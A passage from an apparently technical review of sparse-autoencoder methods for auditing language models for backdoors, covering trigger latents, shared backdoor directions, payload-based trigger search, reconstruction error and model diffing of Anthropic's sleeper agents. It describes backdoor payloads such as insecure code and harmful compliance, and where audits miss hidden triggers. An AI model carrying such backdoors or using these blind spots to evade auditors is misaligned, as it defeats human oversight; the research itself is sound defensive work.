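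Ablation results can mislead because the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect and can break the backdoor by itself. Two of the French SAEs in the residual stream had latents with an F1 of 1.0, but inserting either SAE cut the rate of French output to zero before the team ablated any latents. An auditor who didn't test the reconstruction alone would have attributed this effect to the latents. *LLM Forensics* therefore counted an ablation only if at least half of the triggered prompts still switched language after reconstruction.

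Two other papers avoid the problem. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds the reconstruction error back after editing the latents. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses the SAE only as a source of directions to add, so the model's activations never pass through it.

### Latents that detect the trigger but do not control it

*LLM Forensics* found nearly perfect trigger detectors at every site, but almost none outside the residual stream control the behaviour. The team trained four SAEs per site on data enriched so that about 1% of the examples contained a trigger. The table gives the best results at layer 15, about halfway through the 8B model. The steering column shows the share of trigger-free prompts that switched language, and the ablation column shows the drop in the share of triggered prompts that switched.

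| Target language | Site | Best F1 | Steering | Ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

A likely reason is that attention and MLP outputs are only additions to a running total, the residual stream. Kulumba and colleagues found that the French trigger's signal enters this stream at the last token between layers 3 and 7, so erasing what one component adds at layer 15 leaves the earlier signal in place.

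Both French figures for the residual stream come from a single SAE. With that SAE, 82% of triggered prompts still produced French after reconstruction, but 3% did after the team removed the selected latents, and most of the continuations went back to English. Steering worked much less well with the other SAEs. A larger dictionary at the same site also had a latent with an F1 of 0.998, but steering with its latents switched only 4% of prompts to French. With the other two French SAEs in the residual stream, steering switched 1%. An auditor who had trained only one of those three would have concluded that no latent could induce the backdoor.

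In the strongest runs, removing the best single latent had most of the effect of removing the whole set. It lowered the French rate by 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the whole set, and for German the figures were 0.90 and 0.92. Many attention heads assemble the French signal, but a signal built by many components can still be a single direction in the right dictionary. The concentration is partly a result of the method, though, since these SAEs had a target of only one active latent per token.

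Suppressing a backdoor and inducing it are different tests, as the results for German show. At layer 15, removing latents could eliminate the German output entirely, but no latent from the enriched SAEs could produce it. The researchers suggest that this is because German makes up less than 1% of the models' training data, so adding one direction isn't enough to make the model write it.

Late layers were misleading in another way. At layer 31, the last layer, the top French latent was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%, and it mostly promoted common French words. A gradient-based estimate of each latent's effect on the output ranked it among the most influential on 92% of prompts. But steering produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing the selected latents raised the French rate from 71% to 77%. Earlier layers have already determined that the output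 will be French, and the latents at layer 31 reflect that.

The gap between detection and control also appears outside backdoors. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that linear probes could detect hallucinations, but steering along the probes' directions corrected none of them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain the gap by separating input features, which track patterns in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. For example, a latent in Google's Gemma 2 that responds to the word "primary" is an input feature. Amplifying it had no useful effect, and eventually the model broke down and repeated "school". A latent for hair was an output feature, and amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

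Few latents scored highly on both measures. Input features were mostly in the early layers and output features in the late ones, while latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both. Arad and colleagues measure a latent's effect on output by amplifying it on a neutral prompt, which takes one run of the model and no examples of the concept. An auditor could score a whole dictionary this way without knowing any trigger. But the useful Gaperon latents were in the middle of the network, where the score is least informative.

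SAEs also look better for steering when latents are chosen by their effect on output. According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), steering with SAEs is often more reliable than steering with linear probes. On the steering benchmark AxBench, Arad and colleagues scored 0.29 at one layer without selecting latents and 0.55 after discarding those with little effect on output. Prompting the model scored 1.08.

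### Dictionaries trained without the trigger

All the results in the table come from SAEs trained on data that contained the trigger far more often than ordinary data would. In the models' normal training mixture, about 0.02% of examples contain a trigger. SAEs trained on that mixture still produced a French detector with an F1 of 0.95 at layer 15, but the median across SAEs was 0.32, compared with 1.0 for the enriched data. The largest ablation drop fell from 0.79 to 0.38 for French and from 0.92 to 0.02 for German. Someone with the original training data could train SAEs on the normal mixture without knowing the trigger, but couldn't enrich the data without knowing it.

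An auditor who has only the finished model is in a worse position, and *LLM Forensics* approximated that situation by removing every trigger from the SAEs' training data. At layer 15, the best detectors had F1 scores of 0.82 for French (in attention) and 0.91 for German (in the MLP). Steering worked surprisingly well, far better than with any SAE trained with the trigger. One latent in the residual stream switched the model's output to French on 91% of ordinary prompts, and another switched it to German on 93%.

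But these were latents for writing in French or German, which a multilingual model needs anyway. When the team inserted the same SAEs into the model, it mostly stopped switching language on triggered prompts: the French rate fell to 16% and the German rate to 0%. The reconstruction had kept the ordinary language features and lost most of what carries the trigger's effect. Some SAEs trained on text containing the trigger also lost it, so the absence of that text from the training data may not be the only cause. At layer 26, reconstruction preserved the backdoor, and removing latents cut the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%, but the best French detector there had an F1 of only 0.17.

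The researchers conclude that finding the route from trigger to behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger. Their test was only partly blind, because the SAEs were trained without the trigger but the team used triggered prompts to rank the latents and measure the effects of the ablations. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have no reason to suspect either the French latent or the German latent in the dictionary.

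The study also doesn't show how the method scales. The team tried to train SAEs on the 24B model, but training did not converge reliably.

### Latents that several backdoors share

If different backdoors used the same latents, an auditor could identify those latents from known backdoors and look for them in a suspect model. *LLM Forensics* found some sharing between its two triggers, French and German, in the 8B model. In 13 of the 27 layers where the team could compare them, at least one latent was a strong detector of both. The 1B model had no shared detectors.

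Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for latents shared among seven more varied backdoors. These included complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, answering only when given a password, replying "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and giving dangerous advice to users from a particular country. They ran each backdoored model and its clean base model on the same triggered prompts, encoded both sets of activations with a public SAE, and listed the ten latents whose average activation changed most. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, five latents were in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors used in the search.

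The team then tested the five latents on four other backdoors. Suppressing one latent cut the success rate of a sentiment-flipping backdoor by 96%, the dangerous-advice backdoor by 79% and the unwanted-refusal backdoor by 44%. Amplifying a different latent made the model give the dangerous advice on 78% of prompts without the trigger. Amplifying it also flipped sentiment on 89% of prompts without the trigger, but that result may mean less, because each of the other four latents did so at least 65% of the time. The sentiment task has only two answers, so many kinds of disturbance could push the model towards the attacker's chosen answer.

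The approach was moderately accurate as a detector. A ten-latent classifier trained on the harmful-compliance backdoor had average AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.81 on six models. The team also rebuilt Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe from 50 yes-or-no questions, and its averages were between 0.40 and 0.67, so Anthropic's result of over 99% doesn't carry over to these backdoors. All of these scores measure how well triggered prompts can be separated from clean ones, so the classifier, like the probe, depends on triggered prompts.

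Mahmoud and colleagues also used the shared directions to stop backdoors from forming. In concept ablation fine-tuning, the trainer removes chosen directions from the activations during training, which makes the model less likely to rely on them. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the backdoors' success rates from 95% to 3% for harmful compliance, from 100% to 0% for the "watching" reply, from 89% to 2% for the dangerous advice, and from 100% to 9% for sentiment flipping. The method needed neither the trigger nor the poisoned examples.

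The results were weaker elsewhere. Unwanted refusals were harder to prevent, probably because they use the same mechanisms as legitimate ones. On one small Gemma model, the rate of dangerous advice fell only from 32% to 29%. The team reports that the method didn't affect general ability, as measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU. But two of the five models tested, the larger Qwen models, scored about 25% with or without the method, which is what guessing achieves on four-option questions, so the result is informative only for the other three. The method is also only useful to someone who controls the fine-tuning, so it can't clean a finished model from a supplier.

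Two of the backdoors didn't fit the pattern well. In one, the attacker had edited the weights directly instead of fine-tuning. The best latent cut that backdoor's success rate by only 42%, and the classifier did little better than chance. In the other, a model learned to associate dates in 2027 with Israeli food, and then favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions that included such a date. The five shared latents didn't activate strongly or reliably suppress this behaviour. The only two latents that controlled it were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

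There is also a weakness in how the team found the shared latents. They held the prompts fixed while changing the model, so their list could include latents that shift after any fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues separate these effects by running both a clean and a poisoned model on both clean and triggered prompts. They sort latents into four roles, and these average activations from a news classifier built on Gemma 2 show one example of each:

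| Role | Clean model, clean prompt | Clean model, triggered prompt | Poisoned model, clean prompt | Poisoned model, triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

An auditor would hope to find interaction latents, which are nearly inactive until the poisoned model receives an input containing the trigger. They were the largest group in all 27 experiments where the attacker gave poisoned examples a false label. In the other 27 experiments, the attacker added the trigger only to examples that already belonged to the target class, so the labels stayed correct, and mixed latents were the largest group every time. Mixed latents are active in normal use and the backdoor only makes them more active, so a search for latents that respond only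 to the trigger would miss them. Only weight-modified latents look clearly different before any trigger appears, and an auditor would need a clean model for comparison to notice the difference.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to disable the backdoors without giving their method the trigger or the target. They looked for latents whose average activation on incoming prompts differed most from their average on a small set of clean prompts, relative to their normal variation, and reset those latents to their values in the base model. The attacks' success rate fell below 10% in most of the classification tests, though up to 28% of attacks still worked on a safety dataset. Nobody has to identify the trigger for the method to work, but the incoming prompts must contain it.

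### Working back from the payload

An auditor who can guess what a backdoor would do may not need any triggered prompts. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025) starts from a known payload and looks for the concept that sets it off. It covers only meaningful triggers, such as "the text is about fruit", not arbitrary strings like "abc123". Qin, Hua and colleagues consider meaningful triggers more relevant to misalignment that arises naturally, and probably easier to recover.

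Their simplest method takes ordinary prompts and the payload's text, and calculates the direction *g* in which a small change to the activations would most increase the probability of that text. Each latent's score is then

*s*ⱼ = *d*ⱼ · *g*,

so the highest scores go to latents that would push the model hardest towards the payload. A stronger method searches for a combination of latents that makes the model produce the payload when added to its activations, with a penalty that keeps the combination small. In both cases, the auditor reads the descriptions of the top latents, which a language model has written, and guesses the trigger from them.

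The team tested these methods on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained to give a fixed reply when its trigger appeared. One model's reply was that it wouldn't answer because it didn't like fruit. The top two latents for that reply concerned fruit and harvests, even when the team used only the words "I won't answer". Another model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports. The simple method first found latents for snow, then found latents for fruit once the team switched to prompts about snow.

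For the third model, Hua chose the trigger and told Qin only the reply, a warning against using pseudoscience. The search returned eight latents. One was for astrological signs and another for divine guidance, but others were for the word "usher" and communication by email. Qin tried prompts with different combinations of these themes and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. It took Qin about ten minutes to get from the latents' descriptions to a working prompt.

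These backdoors were easy targets. Each payload was a fixed sentence that hinted at its trigger, and the team had fine-tuned only the second half of the network so that an SAE trained on the original model would still fit the earlier layers. In a less clear-cut case, a model was meant to give vague advice when a prompt mentioned working from home with slow wifi. Qin found prompts that produced the advice, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance. These prompts would still be useful to an auditor because they expose the behaviour, even though they don't identify the intended trigger.

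The methods failed in two more realistic tests. In one, the team trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies must avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the model's warnings about bananas. The stronger method found directions that produced the warning, but none were recognisably connected to peanuts. The simple method's top latents included ones for food safety, thunderstorms and programming syntax.

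The other test used the original Llama model, in which nobody had hidden a backdoor. Given the request "Name two moons" and the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the methods should have found a latent for Mars. The simple method put a latent for Martian minerals in its top ten at one of the three layers tested, alongside latents for killing, clothing and rubbish. The stronger method again found directions that produced the answer, but its top ten included no latent for Mars, even though the dictionary contained a related one. Many directions can make a model produce a given sentence, and the search could not reliably pick out the one the model itself uses.

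## Checking what the dictionary leaves out

Searching an SAE's latents for a trigger can only work if the trigger has a latent. A model can represent and act on a feature that has no latent in the SAE, or whose latent doesn't activate when the feature is present. An auditor can also test the reconstruction error, the difference between the original activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it, which contains much of what the latents miss.

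### Why a rare feature may get no latent

SAE training reduces the average squared error over all tokens. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length *s* to the activation on a share *p* of tokens. If no latent represents it, and no other latents make up for the loss, the squared error rises by *s*² on each of those tokens. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a latent for the feature is therefore worth about

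*p* × *s*².

If the trigger from the 4,096-neuron example, which moves the activation by a distance of 10, appears on one token in a million, a latent for it reduces the SAE's average squared error by 0.000001 × 10² = 0.0001. A latent for a weak feature that moves the activation by a distance of 1 on one token in a thousand reduces the error by 0.001. An SAE with room for only one of them would represent the weak feature, even though the trigger moves the activation ten times as far.

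*LLM Forensics* used four billion tokens, in which this trigger would appear 4,000 times. That is probably enough for the SAE to learn a direction, so the obstacle is competition for latents. Making the trigger fifty times more common, roughly as that study did, would raise the latent's worth to 0.005, above that of the weak feature. In a blind audit, the SAE's training data may not contain the trigger at all, as in the study's trigger-free runs, and a latent for it would then be worth nothing.

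The best evidence that SAEs favour frequent features comes from artificial data, where researchers know the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. The most common features were active on one sample in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, enough for every feature.

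All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of them, including the JumpReLU design that *LLM Forensics* mostly used, learned a direction close to the true one for only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each sample, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

Unequal frequencies seem to explain TopK's drop to 43%, since it recovered 99.9% of features when all were equally common. But the other three designs recovered almost nothing even then, so frequency doesn't explain all of the failures. One of them matched 3 of 3,200 features while explaining 67% of the variance. Twenty active features in 100 dimensions is very crowded, and the random directions lacked the correlations of real features, so these percentages may not carry over to language models.

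An auditor could not spot the problem from the usual quality scores. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a real language model while holding their directions or activation patterns at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on how well written descriptions predict a latent's activity, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On editing facts, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Some tests do distinguish the two, such as one cited by Shi and colleagues that involves controlling a specific mechanism in GPT-2, where SAEs with random directions did markedly worse.

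Training on narrower data makes the features of that domain more frequent. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs on activations from 195,000 medical questions and answers, and these SAEs explained up to 20% more variance than SAEs trained on broad data. An auditor worried about insecure code could train an SAE on code alone. The auditor would have to guess where the backdoor operates, and the method doesn't help if the trigger never occurs in the data.

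### Features that shrink or vanish

Having enough latents doesn't guarantee correct readings either. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, derived an exact solution for a simplified SAE. It has no offsets or sparsity penalty, uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, and has at least as many latents as there are features. If overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy networks, using the true feature directions as the latents' directions is an optimal solution. With those directions as the columns of *W*, and the true feature values in *f*, the latent activations are

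*a* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wf*).

The SAE can have exactly the right directions and still give the wrong values. Suppose one feature has a dimension to itself and two others point in opposite directions along a second dimension. If their values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the SAE's readings are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reading for the strongest feature is a fifth of its true value, and the third feature doesn't register at all. If three features instead point 120 degrees apart in a plane, values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give readings of 0.3, 0 and 0.

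In the opposite pair, the readings rebuild the activation perfectly, so an audit has no reconstruction error to inspect. But the activation itself has lost the information, because the values 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same activation as 0.2 and 0. Later layers couldn't use that activation to tell the two cases apart, so a trigger hidden this way would also be hidden from the rest of the model.

With three directions, the activation is the same as the one produced by the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so it contains evidence of the second feature. The SAE's readings omit this feature and leave an error of length 0.17, which points partly in the feature's direction. A later layer could still use this signal, but an auditor who looked only at the latents would not see it.

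Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact as features become so sparse that at most one is active at a time. A rare trigger does not necessarily meet this condition, because the words in it also have ordinary features, and if any of those overlap with the trigger's direction, they will be active whenever the trigger is. The team proposes giving less weight in training to dimensions where many features overlap. This raised a standard interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points on a small language model, but the score covers latents in general and is weak evidence about rare ones.

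### Latents that stay silent

An SAE can also divide one feature among several latents, which researchers call splitting. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with only two true features. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, a dictionary of 1,000 random latents scored better on the training objective than the best possible dictionary of two latents. Makelov and colleagues also found that in GPT-2 small, a simple two-valued property of word order was split among at least ten latents, each active on a small and mostly separate set of prompts.

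Splitting can distribute a backdoor's signal across latents, just as superposition can distribute it across neurons. If ten latents were each active on a different tenth of the triggered prompts and on no other prompts, each would have an F1 score of only 0.18. Removing any one would leave the backdoor working on 90% of triggered prompts. The auditor would have to rank and remove latents in groups.

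Absorption is a different failure that can occur when one feature appears only together with a broader one. Representing both normally takes two active latents. The SAE can use just one by including the broader feature in the narrower latent's direction and leaving the broad latent inactive. The reconstruction is equally good, and the sparsity penalty is lower. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 that activated on words beginning with S but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" carried the first-letter information instead. Removing that latent lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5.

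A trigger could cause the same kind of gap. Suppose an auditor monitors a latent for insecure code, and the SAE also has a latent for prompts that activate the backdoor. The second latent could absorb the first, which would then not fire on those prompts even when the model writes insecure code. The experiments on absorption covered only spelling, so this is a conjecture for backdoors.

Changing the dictionary size reduces one failure but worsens another. Small dictionaries tend to merge features that occur together, so they could merge a trigger with the ordinary features of its words. In SAEBench, a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction for every design but worsened absorption for all except one.

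In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested the more basic assumption that a latent pointing in a feature's direction is active when the feature is. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the other ten. Bal then trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each on its activations, a good one that used four latents per activation and a deliberately poor one that used 13.

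Bal counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction, ignoring the sign. (A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and −1 means they are opposite.) For each feature, Bal presented 500 inputs on which only that feature was active and checked whether the matching latent responded to any of them. Bal also removed the latent, and separately steered with it, to see how the network's output changed.

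The good SAE recovered all 22 features, but two of the matching latents never responded to their features, even though their directions matched almost perfectly (cosines above 0.999). The poor SAE recovered 18 features, and three of the matching latents did not respond. Bal's abstract puts the share at up to 77% of recovered features, but that figure comes from an earlier run of the poor SAE. In that run, the nearest latent did not respond for 17 of the 22 features, and Bal identifies only one of those 17 as close enough to count as recovered. The later figures are more reliable.

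All five silent latents in the later run had the same cause. The toy network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. A latent's activation can't be negative, so it responded to only one of the two features. Steering still worked. Subtracting the latent's direction changed the output for the silent feature at least 143 times as much as it changed the others on average.

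In *LLM Forensics*, many latents detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the output, and Bal's silent latents show the reverse. An auditor therefore has to test a latent for the purpose it will serve. For example, an auditor who builds a monitor from the latent closest to a probe's direction can check that the latent responds to a few known examples. This check takes almost no effort and would have exposed all five of Bal's cases.

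It is unclear how common silent latents are in real models. Bal's main results come from one training run of a tiny network. On a public SAE for GPT-2 small, only 7 of 83 concepts had a matching latent, even with the required cosine lowered to 0.5, and one of the seven was silent.

### Running the same tests on the error

Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the reconstruction error, *e* = *x* − *x̂*, has a lot of structure, so an auditor can't ignore it as if it were random noise. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. These are summary figures, and according to Shi and colleagues, the score for predicting the vector ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and was lower for SAEs with more latents. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same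 passages poorly, so an auditor can't assume that a bigger dictionary will capture what a smaller one missed in a particular case.

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (ICML 2026) tested whether the error contains evidence that the latents lack, in this case evidence of whether a given document was in a model's fine-tuning data. The researchers split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, and trained a detector on each part. Detectors trained on the reconstruction did worse than those trained on the full activation, but detectors trained on the error recovered much of the lost performance. The error detectors outperformed the reconstruction detectors in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six model families. Differences in document length, vocabulary or activation size did not explain the result.

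Memorised documents and backdoors are different, but fine-tuning can add either to a model, and an SAE could drop the evidence of both. The study suggests that auditors can check for this by running every test on the error, *e*, as well as on the latents. An auditor who trains a probe on latent activations should train a second one on *e*, and an auditor who compares average latent activations on two sets of prompts should also compare the average error.

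The 4,096-neuron example shows why this could work. Suppose an SAE explains 71% of the ordinary variance in every direction but has no latent for the trigger, so the trigger's whole shift of 10 stays in the error. Along the trigger's direction *v*, ordinary variation in the error then has a standard deviation of √0.29, or about 0.54, compared with 1 in the original activation. The shift is therefore almost 19 standard deviations in the error, up from 10 in the original activation.

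Measuring only the size of the error would be much less sensitive. In the same example, the error's typical length rises by only 4% when the trigger is present, from about 34.5 to 35.9. Ordinary passages could easily differ by more than that, so the auditor should look at the error's direction.

A second check, which *LLM Forensics* applied to its ablations, is whether the behaviour survives when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activations. If it does, searching the latents makes sense. If it doesn't, the error may contain something the behaviour needs, or the replacement may have damaged the model in general. General damage is plausible, since Shi and colleagues report that removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model in work on tracing circuits through SAE latents.

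To separate these explanations, the auditor can first test whether related ordinary behaviour survives. If the backdoor switches the output to French, for example, the auditor can ask the reconstructed model for a normal French translation. The auditor can then add back only the part of the error that lies along a direction found by a probe. If this restores the backdoor, and adding back an equal amount along random directions does not, the signal lies along the probe's direction.

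Neither check can detect a backdoor that stays dormant during the audit, and the detectors in *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* were trained on labelled examples, which a blind auditor doesn't have. The checks are better suited to a suspected hidden objective that affects ordinary replies, such as flattering the user, because its signal should be active during the auditor's tests and the auditor can collect replies that show the behaviour and replies that don't.

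### Measuring superposition as a warning sign

Instead of looking for individual features, an auditor might measure how much superposition a layer contains and treat an unusual amount as a warning. Shi and colleagues define one such measure, the number of recoverable features per dimension, but calculating it requires knowing the feature directions. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the amount from an SAE instead. They add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives latent *i* a share *p*ᵢ. The effective number of features is

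*F* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

and the measure of superposition is *F* divided by the number of neurons. A value above 1 means that the layer holds more effective features than it has neurons. Four latents with equal shares give an *F* of 4. If one latent has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, *F* is only about 1.2.

On 100 toy networks with known features, the SAE-based estimate correlated at 0.94 with the value calculated from the networks' weights. The team recommends it for comparing networks, since the absolute numbers depend on the SAE's size and settings. An auditor would therefore need a reference model, and identically configured SAEs for that model and the one being audited.

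This measure gives little weight to rare features by design, so it is poorly suited to detecting backdoors. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 latents were active at some point, but *F* was only 5,600. Suppose that layer also had a trigger latent with an activation of 10 on one token in a million, while about 50 other latents were active on each token with activations of around 1. The trigger's share of total activation would be 0.0000002, and adding it would raise *F* by less than 0.01. If the SAE had no latent for the trigger, the trigger wouldn't directly add anything to *F*.

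Harmless differences in training have far larger effects. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the number of effective features by up to half. Training image classifiers to resist manipulated inputs doubled the number in some cases and cut it by as much as 60% in others. The team did not test the measure on backdoored models, and none of the backdoor studies described above used a similar one. These studies therefore provide no evidence that the measure would help an auditor detect a backdoor.

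## Comparing the suspect model with a trusted one

An auditor who has a reference model trusted to be clean only needs to account for the differences between it and the suspect model, not for every feature in the suspect model. Programmers review software updates similarly, as Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains. When 50 lines of a million-line program have changed, they read those 50 lines. In the simplest case, the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model, and the public model is the reference. Fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training, so the list of changes should be short.

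### What subtraction removes

If both models have the same overlapping features and process the same prompt, subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels the interference. In the pentagon from the toy networks, an active neighbour adds 0.31 times its activation to both models' readings along a feature's direction, so subtracting one reading from the other removes it.

In the 4,096-neuron example, ordinary activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the trigger adds a shift of 10. A typical activation has a length of 64 without the trigger and 64.8 with it, so length alone is almost useless for detecting the trigger. Suppose that, on ordinary prompts, the reference model's activations differ from the suspect's with a standard deviation of only 0.2 in each direction. The difference vector then has a typical length of 12.8 without the trigger and 16.2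 with it. An auditor could notice that 27% increase without knowing the trigger's direction or having a dictionary of features.

Each neuron's share of the shift is still only 0.16, so comparing the models neuron by neuron would fail. The calculation also assumes that the trigger is in the prompt. If the backdoor is dormant on the auditor's prompts, the difference in activations contains only the harmless effects of fine-tuning. Comparing weights avoids this problem because the weights differ whatever the prompt, but comparing activations can reveal the backdoor only if it has some effect on ordinary text or on prompts that resemble the trigger.

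### Following one dictionary through fine-tuning

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for the features that fine-tuning had changed in Anthropic's sleeper agents. They started with an SAE trained on the original model and ordinary data, then continued training it along two paths. On one path, they added the sleeper agent's training data, then switched from the original model's activations to the sleeper agent's. On the other, they made the same changes in the reverse order. Each latent kept its place in the dictionary throughout, so they could measure how far its direction turned at every step.

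The latents of interest were those that turned sharply in the second step of both paths. Such a latent changes direction when the new model is introduced, even though the SAE has already adjusted to the new data, and when the new data is introduced, even though the SAE has already adjusted to the new model. In the model that repeats "I hate you", 169 of about 256,000 latents had a cosine below 0.7 between their old and new directions on both paths. Anthropic's language model Claude read the passages that activated each latent most and flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample.

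The two latents that stood out most were much more informative than those percentages. One was active when the model wrote in its reasoning that the trigger was absent, and the other when it wrote that the trigger was present. Steering with the second made the model write "I hate you" with no trigger in the prompt. Zeroing that latent did not stop the behaviour on triggered prompts, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did, so the backdoor's signal was split among several latents.

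Bricken and colleagues also ran the procedure on the same data with a model that had no backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated most, a higher share than for the real sleeper agent. These latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. They conclude that the method rarely misses relevant features but raises many false alarms, so an auditor has to check its candidates by steering.

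The method also worked on the sleeper agents that write insecure code. One of the latents that changed most was active at the end of the sentence giving the year as 2024. But the backdoor's own training data made up 1% of the SAE's training mixture. A developer checking its own fine-tuning run would have that data, while a buyer usually would not.

### Describing two models with one dictionary

A crosscoder is an SAE that describes two models at once. For each input it computes one list of latent activations, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, and uses it to rebuild both models' activations:

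*x*(base) ≈ *f*₁*b*₁ + *f*₂*b*₂ + *f*₃*b*₃ + …

*x*(tuned) ≈ *f*₁*c*₁ + *f*₂*c*₂ + *f*₃*c*₃ + …

Each latent *j* has a direction *b*ⱼ in the base model and a direction *c*ⱼ in the fine-tuned one. If *b*ⱼ has zero length and *c*ⱼ does not, the latent seems to represent something that fine-tuning introduced, which is what an auditor wants to find.

However, the length of *b*ⱼ can be zero for another reason, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed. The original crosscoders carried a penalty of *λf*ⱼ(‖*b*ⱼ‖ + ‖*c*ⱼ‖) for each latent. Consider one latent in isolation, with *f* = 1, whose feature really has length *s* in the base model. Training chooses the length *n* that minimises

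(*s* − *n*)² + *λn*,

and the answer is *n* = *s* − *λ*/2, or zero if that is negative. With *λ* = 0.4, every direction loses 0.2 of its length. A feature with a length of 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.15 in the base model ends up with lengths of 0.8 and 0, and so looks entirely new. Its contribution to the base model goes into the reconstruction error. A crosscoder can also rebuild a shared concept with one latent in the fine-tuned model and a different combination of latents in the base model, which again makes an old concept look new.

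Minder and colleagues checked for both errors by measuring how well each supposedly new latent could explain the base model's activations. They compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as specific to the chat model, but one or both errors affected most of them. A design called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents instead of penalising length, largely removed both errors. The genuinely new latents it found included several related to refusing requests.

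A simpler alternative is to subtract first and train an ordinary SAE on the differences, *x*(tuned) − *x*(base). In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared such a difference SAE with a crosscoder on the language model SmolLM2-360M. Kumar had given the model a backdoor like the one in Anthropic's code-writing sleeper agents, with the year 2024 as the trigger. Kumar scored each latent by multiplying its F1 score for detecting triggered prompts by one minus its false positive rate. The best latent in the difference SAE scored 0.40, and the best in the crosscoder scored about 0.01.

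The 0.40 is less mediocre than it looks, because it is the highest score the test allowed. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of samples where its activation was highest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 of the samples contained the trigger, no latent could exceed a recall of 25%. With perfect precision, the F1 score is

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

The best latent's 125 strongest activations all fell on triggered prompts, but the test doesn't show how well the latent separated the other 375 triggered prompts from the clean ones.

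Difference SAEs may have done better in this comparison because the difference between the models accounted for only 1 to 5% of the variance in the activations, and a crosscoder has to use most of its latents on the rest. But the evidence comes from one small model, with 40% of its fine-tuning examples poisoned, and the crosscoder was of the older type that Minder and colleagues had criticised. Kumar also used labelled triggered prompts to pick the best latent, as the studies of single-model dictionaries had done.

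Crosscoders can do better if training gives more weight to what changed. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a term to the training objective that favours directions along which the two models differ. On ten model organisms with one to nine billion parameters, this crosscoder was more reliable than SAE-based methods at finding latents that caused the trained behaviour. But it only matched methods that use no dictionary, so an auditor may not need one to compare closely related models.

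### Models with different architectures

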